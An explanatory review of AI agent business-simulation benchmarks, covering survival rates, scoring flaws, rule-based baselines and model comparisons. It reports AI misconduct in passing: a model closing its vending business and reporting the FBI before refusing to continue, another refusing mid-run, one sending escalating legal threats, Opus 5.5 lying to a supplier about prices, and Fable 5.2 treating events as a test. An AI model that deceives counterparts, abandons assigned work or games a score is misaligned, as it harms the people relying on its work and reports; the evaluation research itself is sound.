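Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second in March, probably based on two runs, but survived three of 50 runs here. The harder rules may explain part of the drop, but so may chance, since a model with a 6% chance of surviving each run would survive at least one of two runs about 12% of the time.

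The timing of the failures matches the first version. Every company reached the first scheduled crisis at month 32. For three of the four models, most companies then failed before the second crisis at month 59. The first crisis is mild, so these companies failed before the recession that was meant to test them.

Gemini 3.5 Flash used nearly its full allowance of 20 tool calls a month, often checking the same balance and market figures repeatedly, and raised no money. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made roughly one tool call every eight months and raised $152M per run. Lu and colleagues found that, across all four models, survival was associated with asking for money during stable months, well before the cash was needed.

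One Grok 4.1 Fast run shows how an agent can wait too long to raise money. At month 31 the company had $14.2M in cash, after losing about $7.4M in a single month. At that rate the cash would last less than two months. The agent wrote that there was "no bankruptcy risk" and closed the books. It asked for equity a month later, when the company had $6.2M left.

Neither the March results nor these include the strongest models available in December 2026. Gemini 3.5 Flash belongs to a later generation than any Google model in the March table, and it did worst of the four. But it comes from Google's faster, cheaper line, so its result is weak evidence about the most capable models of its generation. The revision's 15.4% pools 23 models, so it can't show whether the newer ones improved. Models have advanced quickly on other long tasks during 2026, so neither survival rate can be taken as a measure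 of what AI can do now.

### What the score rewards

The score adds the company's cash to five times its yearly revenue, without adjusting for its debts or the number of shares it sold to raise the cash. An agent can therefore score well by raising money and leaving it in the bank.

Qwen3.5-9B, the best model, ended its runs with an average of $65.3M in cash, about four-fifths of its average score of $78.8M. The averages imply that its surviving companies had revenue of only about $3.5M a year, which added roughly $18M to each one's score. The average run took in $92.4M from investors and lenders, more than the company was worth by the simulator's measure.

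The company borrowed $21.8M of that money. The table doesn't show how much it had repaid by the end, but if it had repaid none, subtracting the debt would cut the average score to $57M. The other $70.5M came from selling shares. At the opening price of $10 a share, the company would have issued about 7 million new shares on top of the original 10.5 million, leaving the original owners with 60% of the company. The actual prices would have varied, but the formula would not account for the dilution at any price.

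An agent could inflate its score by borrowing near the end. If it asked for a $40M loan around month 125 and received $34M before the last month, its score would rise by $34M, less perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars in interest, although the company would be no better off. None of the published traces shows a model doing this deliberately. Subtracting outstanding debt and the money raised from new shares would remove the incentive, and the score would come closer to measuring whether the finance chief had added any value.

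The flaw affects the March ranking of the models less than it affects comparisons between surviving runs, because bankrupt runs score zero and the averages depend mostly on how many runs survive. GLM-5's average of $29.2M comes from a single surviving run, which must have scored about $146M, while Qwen3.5-9B's four surviving runs averaged $98.5M. GLM-5 also borrowed more per run than any other model, so part of this difference could be debt that the formula never deducts.

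Because the time-averaged scores of Lu and colleagues also emphasize cash, agents can go bankrupt less often and still score lower. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given MemoryBank, a memory system that stores summaries of past experience, survival rose from 44% to 56% but the average score fell from $78.9M to $56.6M. The agents with MemoryBank had raised less money, $97M per run instead of $152M.

### Would a simple rule have survived?

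If early fundraising explains most of the difference between models, a short script might do as well as any of them. It could request a large equity round every month from the start until one succeeds, then request another whenever cash falls below a set level.

Qwen3.5-9B's record makes this plausible. Like GPT-5.4, it first judged the company's risk to be low. But by month 3 it had asked for money, saying that the loan book was shrinking and "we need to grow the portfolio aggressively". This reason was mistaken, because the rules don't let the agent put money into new loans. The request still helped, because in this simulator an agent that asks early does better than one that waits for a sound reason.

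A rough calculation suggests that the rule's first step would nearly always work. The strict case worked out earlier assumes that a company has one request pending at a time and that each has a 50% chance of success. That chance is not an overestimate for most of the models in March, which had at least half their requests succeed. Under these assumptions, a company with two years of cash would have about a 98.5% chance of getting its money in time. Companies that raised nothing lasted around 40 months on average, so most had more than two years.

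One round is less certain to last until month 132. Qwen3.5-9B's companies started with $15M, raised $92.4M and ended with $65.3M, so they used about $42M on average, perhaps partly to repay loans. A successful request for $80M brings in at least $56M, which would more than cover that amount. An unlucky company could still run out of cash in its worst months, and because Lu and colleagues' version limits each raise, the rule would require several requests there.

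The first version of EnterpriseArena doesn't test a rule of this kind, and the revised abstract doesn't mention one. Other business simulators do compare models with fixed strategies. In CEO Arena, Yan and colleagues found that a fixed strategy ranked fourth, ahead of five of the eight language models. In Business Arena, Pan and colleagues report that the best expert-designed strategy earned more than twice the best model's average. Without such a baseline in EnterpriseArena, nobody can tell how much of Qwen3.5-9B's 80% reflects judgement and how much reflects a habit of asking.

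Lu and colleagues came closest to testing a rule when they gave agents a written procedure in the form of a small diagram of steps. Before each decision, the model turns the relevant part of the diagram into advice for itself. After each batch of practice runs, the model proposes changes to the diagram, and the software keeps a change only if the average score on a separate set of runs doesn't fall.

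In the first round, Gemini 3.5 Flash went from an empty diagram to a routine of checking the bank balance, running a forecast, saving a note, looking at the market, and then deciding whether to raise money. The second round added a step to reread the notes at the start of each month, and a later round removed the option to pass. Without the procedure, Flash survived none of its 20 test runs. It survived 14 with the first version and 17 with the final one. Tool calls fell from 18.6 a month to about 3, and the money raised went from nothing to $82M per run. Flash survived 19 runs with an intermediate version, but Lu and colleagues reported the final one because choosing a version by its test results would have overstated how well the method works.

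The model still chose when to ask and for how much, so this isn't a true rule baseline. The benefit also varied widely between models and procedures. In the separate 50-run comparison, a procedure raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's survival from 6% to 34%, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.001). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast each gained 14 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.2 for each). Flash had survived 17 of 20 runs with the routine it developed, but it survived none of its 50 runs with the procedure in this comparison. It started raising money, but only $9.4M per run, and its companies lasted an average of seven months longer before going bankrupt.

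## Do models do better when they can run the whole company?

Models that run the whole company in CEO-Bench avoid bankruptcy more often than models that only raise money in EnterpriseArena, but they rarely make a profit. In the July 2026 version of CEO-Bench, 23 of 48 runs reached the end, compared with about one in six in EnterpriseArena. Only three of the 16 models finished any run with more than the $1M they started with.

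The two survival rates come from different models and from runs of very different lengths (500 days and 11 years), so the gap doesn't prove that running the whole company is easier. But it probably matters that the finance chief in EnterpriseArena can't cut costs, while the agent in CEO-Bench can cut nearly all of them. Some models survived mainly by doing so.

### A start-up with no investors

Chen and colleagues put the agent in charge of a start-up that sells AI software by subscription. The start-up begins with $1M in cash and no customers. In each simulated week, the agent can take any number of turns (steps of its loop) before moving on to the next. It has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research, adding computing capacity and negotiating with business customers.

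The agent uses these tools by writing Python programs. It can also query a database of 19 tables, which cover things such as orders, subscriptions, support tickets and cash movements. A single program can look up every customer who is likely to cancel and offer each one a discount. A model that programs well can therefore use that skill much more than it could in EnterpriseArena, which allows one action a month.

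The market has 26 customer groups, and the agent has to pay for market research to discover most of them. Customers within a group are similar, but each has a private budget and a private standard of quality that rises with the price. When a subscription comes up for renewal, the customer chooses the available plan that exceeds their standard by the most, or cancels if no plan meets it.

The quality a customer experiences depends on the product, but outages, unanswered support tickets and in-app advertising all lower it. A tight usage quota saves on computing costs, but if it is less than the customer needs, it scales down the quality of their whole experience. The agent cannot see the resulting satisfaction.

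Customer expectations also rise from time to time, when a competitor improves its product. Part of each rise is random, and part depends on the company's lead from general improvements, because the competitor can match 20% to 50% of that lead at once. Improvements aimed at one customer group are harder to copy in full. The economy also goes through cycles, and the agent receives economic data late.

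Nearly all of this runs on fixed formulas. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, a technology news report on the June version, the researchers wanted to avoid a weakness they saw in Vending-Bench, where a language model plays the supplier and an agent can win concessions by making promises it can't keep.

The simulator leaves out fundraising, legal compliance and security to keep each run affordable. It also reduces the product to a quality score, so an agent can't rescue the company by inventing something new. Without investors or lenders, the agent can spend only the opening $1M and whatever customers pay. CEO-Bench therefore tests control of spending without fundraising, and EnterpriseArena does the reverse, though a real founder has to do both.

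### Why the money goes out first

The company's cash changes each day by a simple rule:

cash tomorrow = cash today + subscription payments + in-app advertising income − the day's costs

The company pays its costs immediately, including computing, capacity, support, product development, advertising and research. But subscription payments arrive only on billing dates, about a month apart, and product improvements may take weeks to affect renewals.

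Growth can drain a company's cash even when every customer is profitable in the long run. Suppose a company spends $60 on advertising to win a customer, who then brings in $20 a month, net of computing costs, starting a month later. If nobody cancels, the company recovers the $60 after three payments. If 20% of the remaining customers cancel each month, the average customer brings in $20, then $16, then $12.80, and the company needs five payments to recover the $60. If 40% cancel each month, the payments never total more than $50.

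An agent that wins 10,000 such customers in a month has spent $600,000 before any of them pays. The cancellation rate, which determines which of the three cases applies, shows only after the first renewals. Until then, the agent can either grow slowly or spend based on a guess about the rate.

In its best run, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spent early, and its cash fell from $1M to about $626,000 by day 30. At that rate, roughly $12,500 a day, the rest would have lasted another 50 days. The company finished with $12.6M, so a cautious finance chief who looked only at the day-30 balance would have stopped a plan that worked. Cash in the bank is a poor guide to how well an agent is doing mid-run, because a model heading for failure could have the same balance on the same day.

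Product development for one customer group also has diminishing returns. The daily gain is proportional to ln(1 + daily spending ÷ $5,000), so doubling the spending from $6,000 to $12,000 a day increases the gain by only 55%. An agent with money left over usually does better to start work for a second group than to double its spending on the first, provided it has found a second group worth serving.

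### The July results

The researchers ran each model three times. The table gives each model's best run by final cash, along with how often its companies failed.

| Model (July 2026) | Best final cash | Bankrupt runs | Average days survived | Turns per week, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12,630,078 | 1 of 3 | 462 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11,313,982 | 2 of 3 | 294 | 26.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,399,209 | 1 of 3 | 378 | 16.6 |
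| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,346 | 0 of 3 | 500 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,126 | 0 of 3 | 500 | 58.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $70,620 | 1 of 3 | 414 | 14.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $64,459 | 1 of 3 | 471 | 20.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $59,625 | 2 of 3 | 286 | 19.4 |
| GLM 5.2 | $54,327 | 2 of 3 | 377 | 25.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $43,598 | 0 of 3 | 500 | 16.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $38,166 | 1 of 3 | 419 | 14.4 |
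| GPT-5.5 | $33,260 | 2 of 3 | 401 | 30.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 156 | 98.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 3 of 3 | 136 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 3 of 3 | 137 | 15.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 36 | 13.5 |
| Rule-based baseline | $15,756,408 | – | – | – |

All three models that made money went bankrupt at least once. The only three that avoided bankruptcy each lost most of their starting cash. An owner who wanted to be sure the company survived would therefore choose a different model from an owner who wanted the highest possible return.

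Reporting the best of three runs favours models with erratic results. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two companies failed around day 190, so its average is $3.8M if a bankrupt run counts as zero. The survival figures imply that Fable 5's third company failed around day 385. Its average must lie between $4.2M and $8.4M, depending on how its second surviving run ended, so Fable 5 is ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on both best run and average. Opus 4.8 averages between $0.8M and $1.6M, so a typical run may well have lost money.

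GPT-5.5 had $6.58M partway through one run, but only one of its companies survived, and that company finished with $33,260. A large balance evidently didn't protect a company from later losses.

All the runs used the same seed, 42. A strategy that suits this market might fail in another, and we can't tell from three runs on a single seed how often that would happen. More runs would be affordable. Fable 5's best run cost $265 in model fees, so 50 runs, the number Lu and colleagues used in their version of EnterpriseArena, would cost about $13,000.

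### A fixed strategy that knew where to advertise

No model in the July table beat the rule-based baseline, a short program with no language model. The program sells three plans at fixed prices of $12, $25 and $55 and serves one customer group. Each day it spends $6,000 on product development for that group, $200 on general development and, from day 20, $750 on advertising. It raises or lowers computing capacity by at most one level a week to match recent use, and spends more on support as it gains customers. If cash falls to $100,000, it stops all development and advertising.

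The program does no market research, offers no discounts and ignores business customers and social media. Yet it finished with $15.76M, 25% more than the best model. Without income, spending on development and advertising would have reduced its cash to the $100,000 floor by about day 130, even before computing and capacity costs. The plan was fairly bold, and it worked because customers started paying in time.

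The comparison favors the program in two ways. The researchers tried 24 versions of it, varying the prices, target groups, spending and cash floor, and reported the best. They also ran all 24 on seed 42, the seed used to test the models. Each model had three attempts and carried nothing over from one to the next. A fairer test would choose the version on some seeds and score it on others.

The program also read from the simulator's settings which advertising channel works best for its chosen group, and it advertised there. The models had to discover the best channel by paying for advertising and studying who signed up. A random choice among the five channels would be right only 20% of the time.

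The baseline shows that a company in this market can turn $1M into more than $15M by choosing one group of customers, improving the product for them every day and sticking to that plan under pressure. Most of the models had the tools to do this but didn't. The baseline can't show that ordinary code manages a company better than a language model, because a person who knew the simulator had already made the hard choices.

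The researchers also estimate an upper limit of $2.2B, far above even $15.76M. They assume that the company serves all 26 groups at the highest prices those groups would accept, then roughly halve the result to allow for friction. Capacity in this plan costs about $75,000 a day and general development another $40,000, which together would use up the opening $1M in nine days. The researchers call the $2.2B a rough measure of headroom and acknowledge that it ignores limits on cash flow. Those limits determine how fast a company that can't raise money can grow, so the true ceiling must be lower, perhaps much lower.

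### The June scores

A month earlier, the same test seemed to support the opposite conclusion about models and rules. In the abstract they published on 16 June, Chen and colleagues named two models that finished above $1M, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. By 30 June, Fable 5 had joined them at the top. All three were ahead of the baseline in the full table that the Chinese financial news site 金融界 printed that day in *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026).

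| Model | Best final cash, June | Best final cash, July | Multiple of the baseline, June | Multiple of the baseline, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15M | $12.63M | 3.0 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.78M | $2.40M | 1.8 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.30M | $0.03M | 1.4 | 0.002 |

Chen and colleagues noted that one of the three runs behind Fable 5's June score stopped because the model refused to continue, and that in the other two, some requests went to Opus 4.8 after refusals. This may have lowered or raised the score, but it can't explain why the other two models' scores fell even further.

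Luck probably doesn't explain the whole change. Of the thirteen models that appear in both tables, eight had a lower best final cash in July, four had the same, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 had a higher one. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven among the nine models that changed would happen about 4% of the time. Whatever caused the drop had little effect on bankruptcies, which ended 20 of the thirteen models' 38 runs in June and 22 of their 39 in July.

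The baseline finished with exactly $15,756,408 both times, and the estimated upper limit also stayed the same. The models' bankruptcies, turns per week and fees all differ, which suggests that the researchers reran the models and either didn't change the rules that affect the baseline or reused its old score.

The simulator may have changed in a part that the baseline never uses, such as market research, discounts or sales to business customers. The Decoder reports that in June GPT-5.5 searched its negotiation records for clues to what customers secretly wanted. A change to negotiations could therefore have lowered GPT-5.5's score sharply without affecting the baseline. Changes to the harness or the instructions could also have lowered the models' scores but not the baseline's. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

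Four rows of the June table in 金融界 also contain values that three runs of one model can't produce. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the longest run is 176 days and the average is 114.3, so the standard deviation of the three runs must be at least 43.6 days, but the table gives 38.6. The rows for Kimi K2.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash have the same problem. No row of the July table has this problem, which is one reason to prefer the later figures.

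Readers could have concluded from CEO-Bench's June results that the best models managed better than a fixed rule, and from its July results that none did. Both sets of results used the same baseline, and two of the three leading models had the same names in both. Claims about whether AI can beat a simple strategy therefore shouldn't rest on one simulator, and anyone who quotes a CEO-Bench score needs to give its version. In both versions, Fable 5 came first, roughly half the runs went bankrupt, and most models finished with less than they started with.

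The newest models in the July table date from the summer of 2026, and their makers have since released stronger ones. Readers looking for later scores could easily confuse this benchmark with another *CEO Bench*, from the AI company Turing, that Weichsel (2026) announced in September. It has more than 500 separate tasks set in the files of a fictional mattress-and-sleep brand that has finished its first financial year. Its scores measure how well a model completes financial and operational work, so they can't be compared with the cash balances here.

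### What the better models did differently

The researchers compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with three of the models that always went bankrupt: Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20.

The first measure was the share of the agent's advertising money that went to the channel that worked best for each customer group. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 beat the 20% that random guessing would give. The other three models fell below it, perhaps because they settled on a channel that sounded plausible and didn't check the results.

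Each week the agent also had to forecast its cash balance four weeks ahead. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than the other models. This comparison uses only forecasts from the first four weeks, when most companies were still operating. The company had few customers then, and most changes in cash came from the agent's own spending. A large error at that stage suggests that the model failed to track what it had committed to pay, which is a more basic failure than misjudging the market.

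The third measure counts how often the agent used the word "if" in its notes, as a sign that it was planning for more than one outcome. The two stronger models used it more. The measure is crude, since a model can write "if" often and never act on it, but the notes do contain contingency plans for what the agent will do if cancellations rise or cash falls below some level.

The comparison is between two of the best models and three of the worst, so almost any measure of general ability would correlate with success. It leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol, which came second. In the June version, GPT-5.5 was among the strong models and, according to The Decoder, scored above average on all three of these measures and on a fourth, how quickly a model notices a competitor's move. In the July runs, GPT-5.5 went bankrupt twice and barely survived the third time. Good forecasting and planning probably help, but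 they didn't protect GPT-5.5 when the test changed.

How the models divided their development money is more informative, because the simulator's rules let competitors copy general improvements more easily than improvements for particular customer groups. A company that spreads its money over the whole product therefore soon loses the progress it paid for. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development budget on improvements for particular customer groups, Opus 4.8 spent 51%, Qwen 3.7 Max 25%, GLM 5.1 19% and Grok 4.20 11%. The baseline spent 97%.

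The amount of activity made little difference. GLM 5.1 took almost 99 turns a week in its best run and went bankrupt in every run, while Fable 5 took about ten. The stronger models got more out of each turn by writing better programs. CEO-Bench has no ready-made forecast like the one that misled GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B in EnterpriseArena, so Fable 5 built its own. On day 469 it wrote a program that tracked which customers would pay in each remaining week and tried several renewal rates. Its central case projected final cash of $12.60M, and the company finished with $12.63M.

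Caution also had drawbacks. In its notes, Opus 4.7 repeatedly wrote about spending less, waiting and protecting cash. It survived two of its three runs, but the better of those two ended with only $70,620. Cutting costs makes a company's cash last longer, but a company that spends nothing on its product falls behind as customers' expectations rise, and its income shrinks.

### Weaker competitors, shorter runs and other harnesses

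The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to test how much the competitors add to the difficulty. The model generally did better when competitors could copy less of the company's progress, and it did much better with no competitors. So at least one model could run a company fairly well in a static market but had trouble keeping up when the standard for a good product kept rising.

The researchers also shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the agents to maximise cash over that period. No model finished above $1M, though The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 had done so in the June version. They take the result as evidence that models struggle to coordinate decisions even toward a short-term goal.

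That reading may be too harsh. An agent has time for perhaps one round of renewals in 50 days, and even Fable 5's successful long run was down more than a third from its opening cash by day 30. An agent that correctly judged it couldn't earn its money back in time would spend almost nothing beyond basic capacity and finish slightly below $1M. To separate good judgement from bad management, the test would need a do-nothing baseline and a demonstration that some strategy can make a profit in 50 days under the July rules.

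The harness made a large difference. In the main results, the harness is a very simple program that lets the agent run commands and edit files. At the start of each simulated week, it clears the conversation and keeps only the instructions and a memory file that the agent maintains. The researchers then ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Both models took fewer turns per simulated day and ended with less money than they had with the simple program. The same thing happened in June with Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex.

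The researchers suspect that the tools' built-in instructions, which were written for software engineering, explain the poor results. An agent that treats each week as a coding task might do what seems necessary and move on. How the tools manage memory could matter just as much over 500 days. Either way, a good score in one harness doesn't carry over to another.

### Companies that end with no customers

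Two of the three models that made money finished their best run with no customers. Opus 4.8 built a large customer base early but had lost all of it by the middle of the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol grew even faster at first, then wound down gradually and had no customers by day 420.

The scoring encourages some of this. Only final cash counts, so anything that pays off after day 500 is worthless to the agent. In the earlier example, a customer costs $60 to win and pays it back over five months, so an agent should stop advertising around day 350. At some point, product development also becomes a waste of money, as does support for customers who won't come up for renewal again. An owner who planned to keep the business would continue paying for all three.

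This could account for the end of GPT-5.6 Sol's run. It explains much less about Opus 4.8, which still had about half the simulation left when its customers were gone. On day 231, a program that Opus 4.8 wrote counted about 13,700 cancellations among roughly 16,000 customers due for renewal in one part of the billing month. The researchers describe its strategy from then on as harvesting, meaning that it took what cash it could from the existing business. With more than 250 days left, rebuilding might have made more money, and the baseline's result suggests that this was possible.

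Opus 4.8 had also dropped to zero customers midway through its best run in June, which it finished with $27.8M. Runs whose scores differed tenfold therefore followed much the same path of quick growth, collapse and a long wait with the money in the bank.

Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers until the last week. On day 469 it had 7,061, who were due to pay about $1.18M at their next renewals. But the business was barely breaking even by then, and cash grew by only $43,000 by the end. Fable 5 was preparing for the end too, with a program that assumed spending on operations would fall from $35,000 a week to $7,000 over the last five weeks.

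An owner would still prefer Fable 5's company to one with the same bank balance and no business, though the difference in value is hard to estimate. EnterpriseArena's formula would add five times yearly revenue, or about $70M, to the cash. That is far too generous for a business that makes almost no profit and whose own forecast had 15% of customers leaving at each monthly renewal. At that rate, if the company stopped winning new customers, about 14% of its customers would remain after a year.

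A simulator could reduce the problem by hiding the end date from the agent, so that it has to allow for the company continuing. It could also run the company for another year on fixed settings after the agent leaves and count the cash then. The present score rewards an agent for running down its product and support just before the end, and either change would penalise this.

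## Do the same failures appear in other simulated businesses?

Some of them do. In most of the other simulators, as in EnterpriseArena, models act on out-of-date information and write sensible plans that they don't follow. Raising money too late is mostly an EnterpriseArena problem, because the other tests don't make a company wait months for new funds. The consequences have become milder over time. In early 2025, models sometimes abandoned their businesses. In a retail test from October 2026, every run finished with more money than it started with, but most earned less than a standard inventory formula did.

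Two newer tests cover a wider range of businesses. *EcoGym* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) has each model manage a vending business, a freelance career and a content platform. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts one agent in charge of 20 vending machines that share a warehouse.

| Test | Starting money | Horizon | Runs per model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench (February 2025) | $500 | Up to 2,000 messages | 5 | Best model averaged $2,218, but sold nothing in its worst run |
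| Vending-Bench 2 (scores to November 2026) | $500 | 1 year | 5 or 6 | Best model averaged $16,484 |
| YC-Bench (April 2026) | $200,000 | 1 year | 3 | 5 of 12 models made a profit on average |
| EcoGym (May 2026 version) | – | 1 year | 5 for vending, 3 for the others | No model led in all three businesses |
| AutoVend (October 2026) | 40,000 yuan | 180 days | 3 | 1 of 5 models beat an inventory rule |

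### The run in which Claude closed the business

In the first Vending-Bench, the agent pays $2 a day for its vending machine. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and orders by email. A second agent, standing in for a worker on site, fills the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. The score is the company's cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices. Five of the nine models that Backlund and Petersson tested finished with more than $500 on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with $2,218, followed by o3-mini with $907, but both had at least one run in which they sold nothing.

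Claude's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. It went wrong when Claude treated an order as delivered although it hadn't arrived, so the second agent reported errors when it tried to load the machine. Claude also misread the rule for ending the run as ten days without sales, when it was ten days in a row without paying the fee.

It searched for a support team that didn't exist, wrote to the company's executives about a "critical system failure", and announced that it was closing the business. The $2 daily fee was still being charged, so it reported a financial crime to the FBI. It then refused to continue because, it said, there was no business left to run. In one of its last messages, it reported $24 in lost fees and $476 remaining, which was enough to cover the fee for 238 days. It could have solved the problem by waiting for the email that announced the delivery.

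Other models made the same mistake about deliveries but reacted differently. In its worst run, o3-mini stopped formatting its tool calls correctly and wrote about 1,300 messages stating what it was going to do without doing it. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods came, and then sent the supplier legal threats every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money.

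Backlund and Petersson examined whether these failures happened because the agents' histories had grown too long. Each agent could see only its latest 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Across the nine models, the day this window filled up correlated only weakly with the day sales stopped (0.167).

That low correlation depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling after 25 days on average but took 111 days to fill its window. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Even that wouldn't prove that a full window causes failure, since both dates depend on how many messages a model uses per simulated day. A more useful direct test found that GPT-4o mini did worse with larger windows than with smaller ones.

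### Vending-Bench 2 and its rising scores

Andon Labs kept the $500 starting balance and $2 daily fee for Vending-Bench 2, but set each run to one year and scored only the final bank balance. It also made the business harder to run: suppliers may overcharge or switch the goods, deliveries come late, reliable suppliers close down, and customers demand refunds. But the agent gets better tools for notes and reminders.

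Scores rose quickly in 2026. In early August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average of three models, at $11,182. (The trade site presents this as a competition result, but Andon Labs lists the same figure as Opus 5's score when operating alone.) The record was $15,515 by late September and $16,484 by mid-November.

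The table combines Andon Labs' September leaderboard with two later sets of scores. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models the same month, each run six times. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from a Chinese AI news outlet, gives the November scores for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model | Month of the figure (2026) | Average final balance |
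|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | September | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | $9,628 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.6 | September | $9,047 |

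Fable 5.2 ranked 12th in November, so about five models outside this table also beat it. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. The record is roughly a quarter of that.

Andon Labs fits a straight line through the record-setting models and gets a gain of $822 a month. The line fits closely (R² = 0.95), but a series made up only of records can't go down, and some newer models made less than older ones. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Fable 5.2 made less than Opus 4.7. Small gaps also mean little with so few runs. Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, but Andon Labs gives a margin of error of more than $1,000 on each score.

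The best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas in the 2025 test every model's daily activity fell sharply after about 120 days. The best models also buy well, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers.

Fable 5.2 bought stock badly. It suspected that it was in a test, and even recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that demand for each product depends on its price elasticity, reference price and base level of sales. With an elasticity of 2, for example, charging 10% more than the reference price reduces sales by about 20%. Knowing this should have helped Fable 5.2 set prices, but it treated a supplier's closure as a trap and customers' complaints as part of the test. It cautiously placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and paid 40% more than it needed to for the same goods. According to Andon Labs' account, as reported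 by 新智元, this caution only partly explains the low score, because Fable 5.2 also bargained weakly and lost track of things.

Purchase prices matter so much here that the suppliers' behaviour affects what the score means. In the first Vending-Bench, GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' emails. CEO-Bench avoids such suppliers because an agent can win them over with empty promises, and a run from September supports this concern. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price, a saving of 26%. Real suppliers also respond to rival quotes, but they can ask to see them, and they remember customers who lied. A high balance in Vending-Bench 2 therefore reflects both running a shop well and persuading another language model.

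### A start-up with dishonest clients

*YC-Bench* puts the agent in charge of a start-up with eight employees, whom it can't fire or replace. The agent earns money by accepting contracts and assigning staff to them. If the staff miss a deadline, the company pays a penalty of 35% of the advertised reward. If each salary is in the middle of its range, the payroll starts at about $47,000 a month, so the opening $200,000 would last a little over four months without income. Each finished contract raises the pay of everyone who worked on it by about 1%, so a hundred contracts with the full staff would at least double the payroll.

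About a third of the clients are dishonest. They offer attractive rewards, but once the agent accepts a job, the amount of work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. The agent is never told which clients are dishonest and has to work it out from failed jobs. Honest clients become more valuable over time, because jobs for a client that fully trusts the company take up to 50% less work.

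The agent sees only its last 20 turns and a scratchpad that it writes itself, so it will forget which clients to avoid unless it notes them there.

In *YC-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27M, GLM-5 with $1.21M, and GPT-5.4 with just over $1M. None of the three went bankrupt, but 14 of the 36 runs across all 12 models did. The three leaders accepted jobs from dishonest clients about a quarter as often as the next best model. The paper attributes 47% of bankruptcies to such clients, but that can't be a share of these 14, because six of 14 is 43% and seven is 50%. The figure may refer to failed jobs, which the paper also sorts by cause.

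GPT-5.4 had gone bankrupt in all five of its EnterpriseArena runs. One likely reason it did better on YC-Bench is that YC-Bench shows the agent its cash, payroll and estimated runway at the start of every turn, whereas EnterpriseArena makes the agent ask. GPT-5.4 often didn't ask when it was running the simulated lender, but it seems to have been able to manage money when it could see the figures. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two tests differ in many other ways, but it would be easy to test by adding the bank balance to EnterpriseArena's monthly instructions.

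### One model, three businesses

EcoGym uses three simulated businesses to test whether skill at one carries over to another. In the vending business, the agent chooses products, orders stock and sets prices. In the freelancing business, it takes on real coding, finance and legal tasks while managing its energy and stress, and failed work raises its stress further. In the ­third, it runs a content platform, where it can take one action a day and must keep the number of daily users from drifting towards zero. The agent has to discover the rules of all three businesses itself.

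Gemini 3 Pro finished the vending business with the highest net worth, about 11,300, which was twice the runner-up's. It also earned the most as a freelancer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on the content platform but last of nine as a freelancer. GLM-5, the runner-up in YC-Bench, came last in the vending business.

Claude won the content platform simulation by working out that its formulas rewarded volume. It produced 643 items of middling quality, while Gemini 3 Pro produced 326 better ones. The ranking would have reversed on a platform whose users cared more about quality.

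Hu and colleagues also varied the number of products in the vending business. Gemini 3 Pro's net worth fell from 14,090 with the smallest range to 11,272 with the largest. A wider range should raise the possible profit, so having more products to choose from made its decisions worse. Gemini 3 Flash did better with more products, so a wider range doesn't hurt every model.

### Shops, warehouses and account books

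Three tests of online retail appeared in the summer of 2026. As Shi and colleagues describe them, MerchantBench gives the agent a single online store in which some results arrive quickly and others slowly. Business Arena covers one cross-border shop and traces gains and losses to particular actions. E-Commerce Bench has up to four stores that share their stock, pay to fulfil orders and receive their money late. Late payment creates a smaller version of the lender's problem, since a store may have to buy next month's stock before it is paid for this month's sales.

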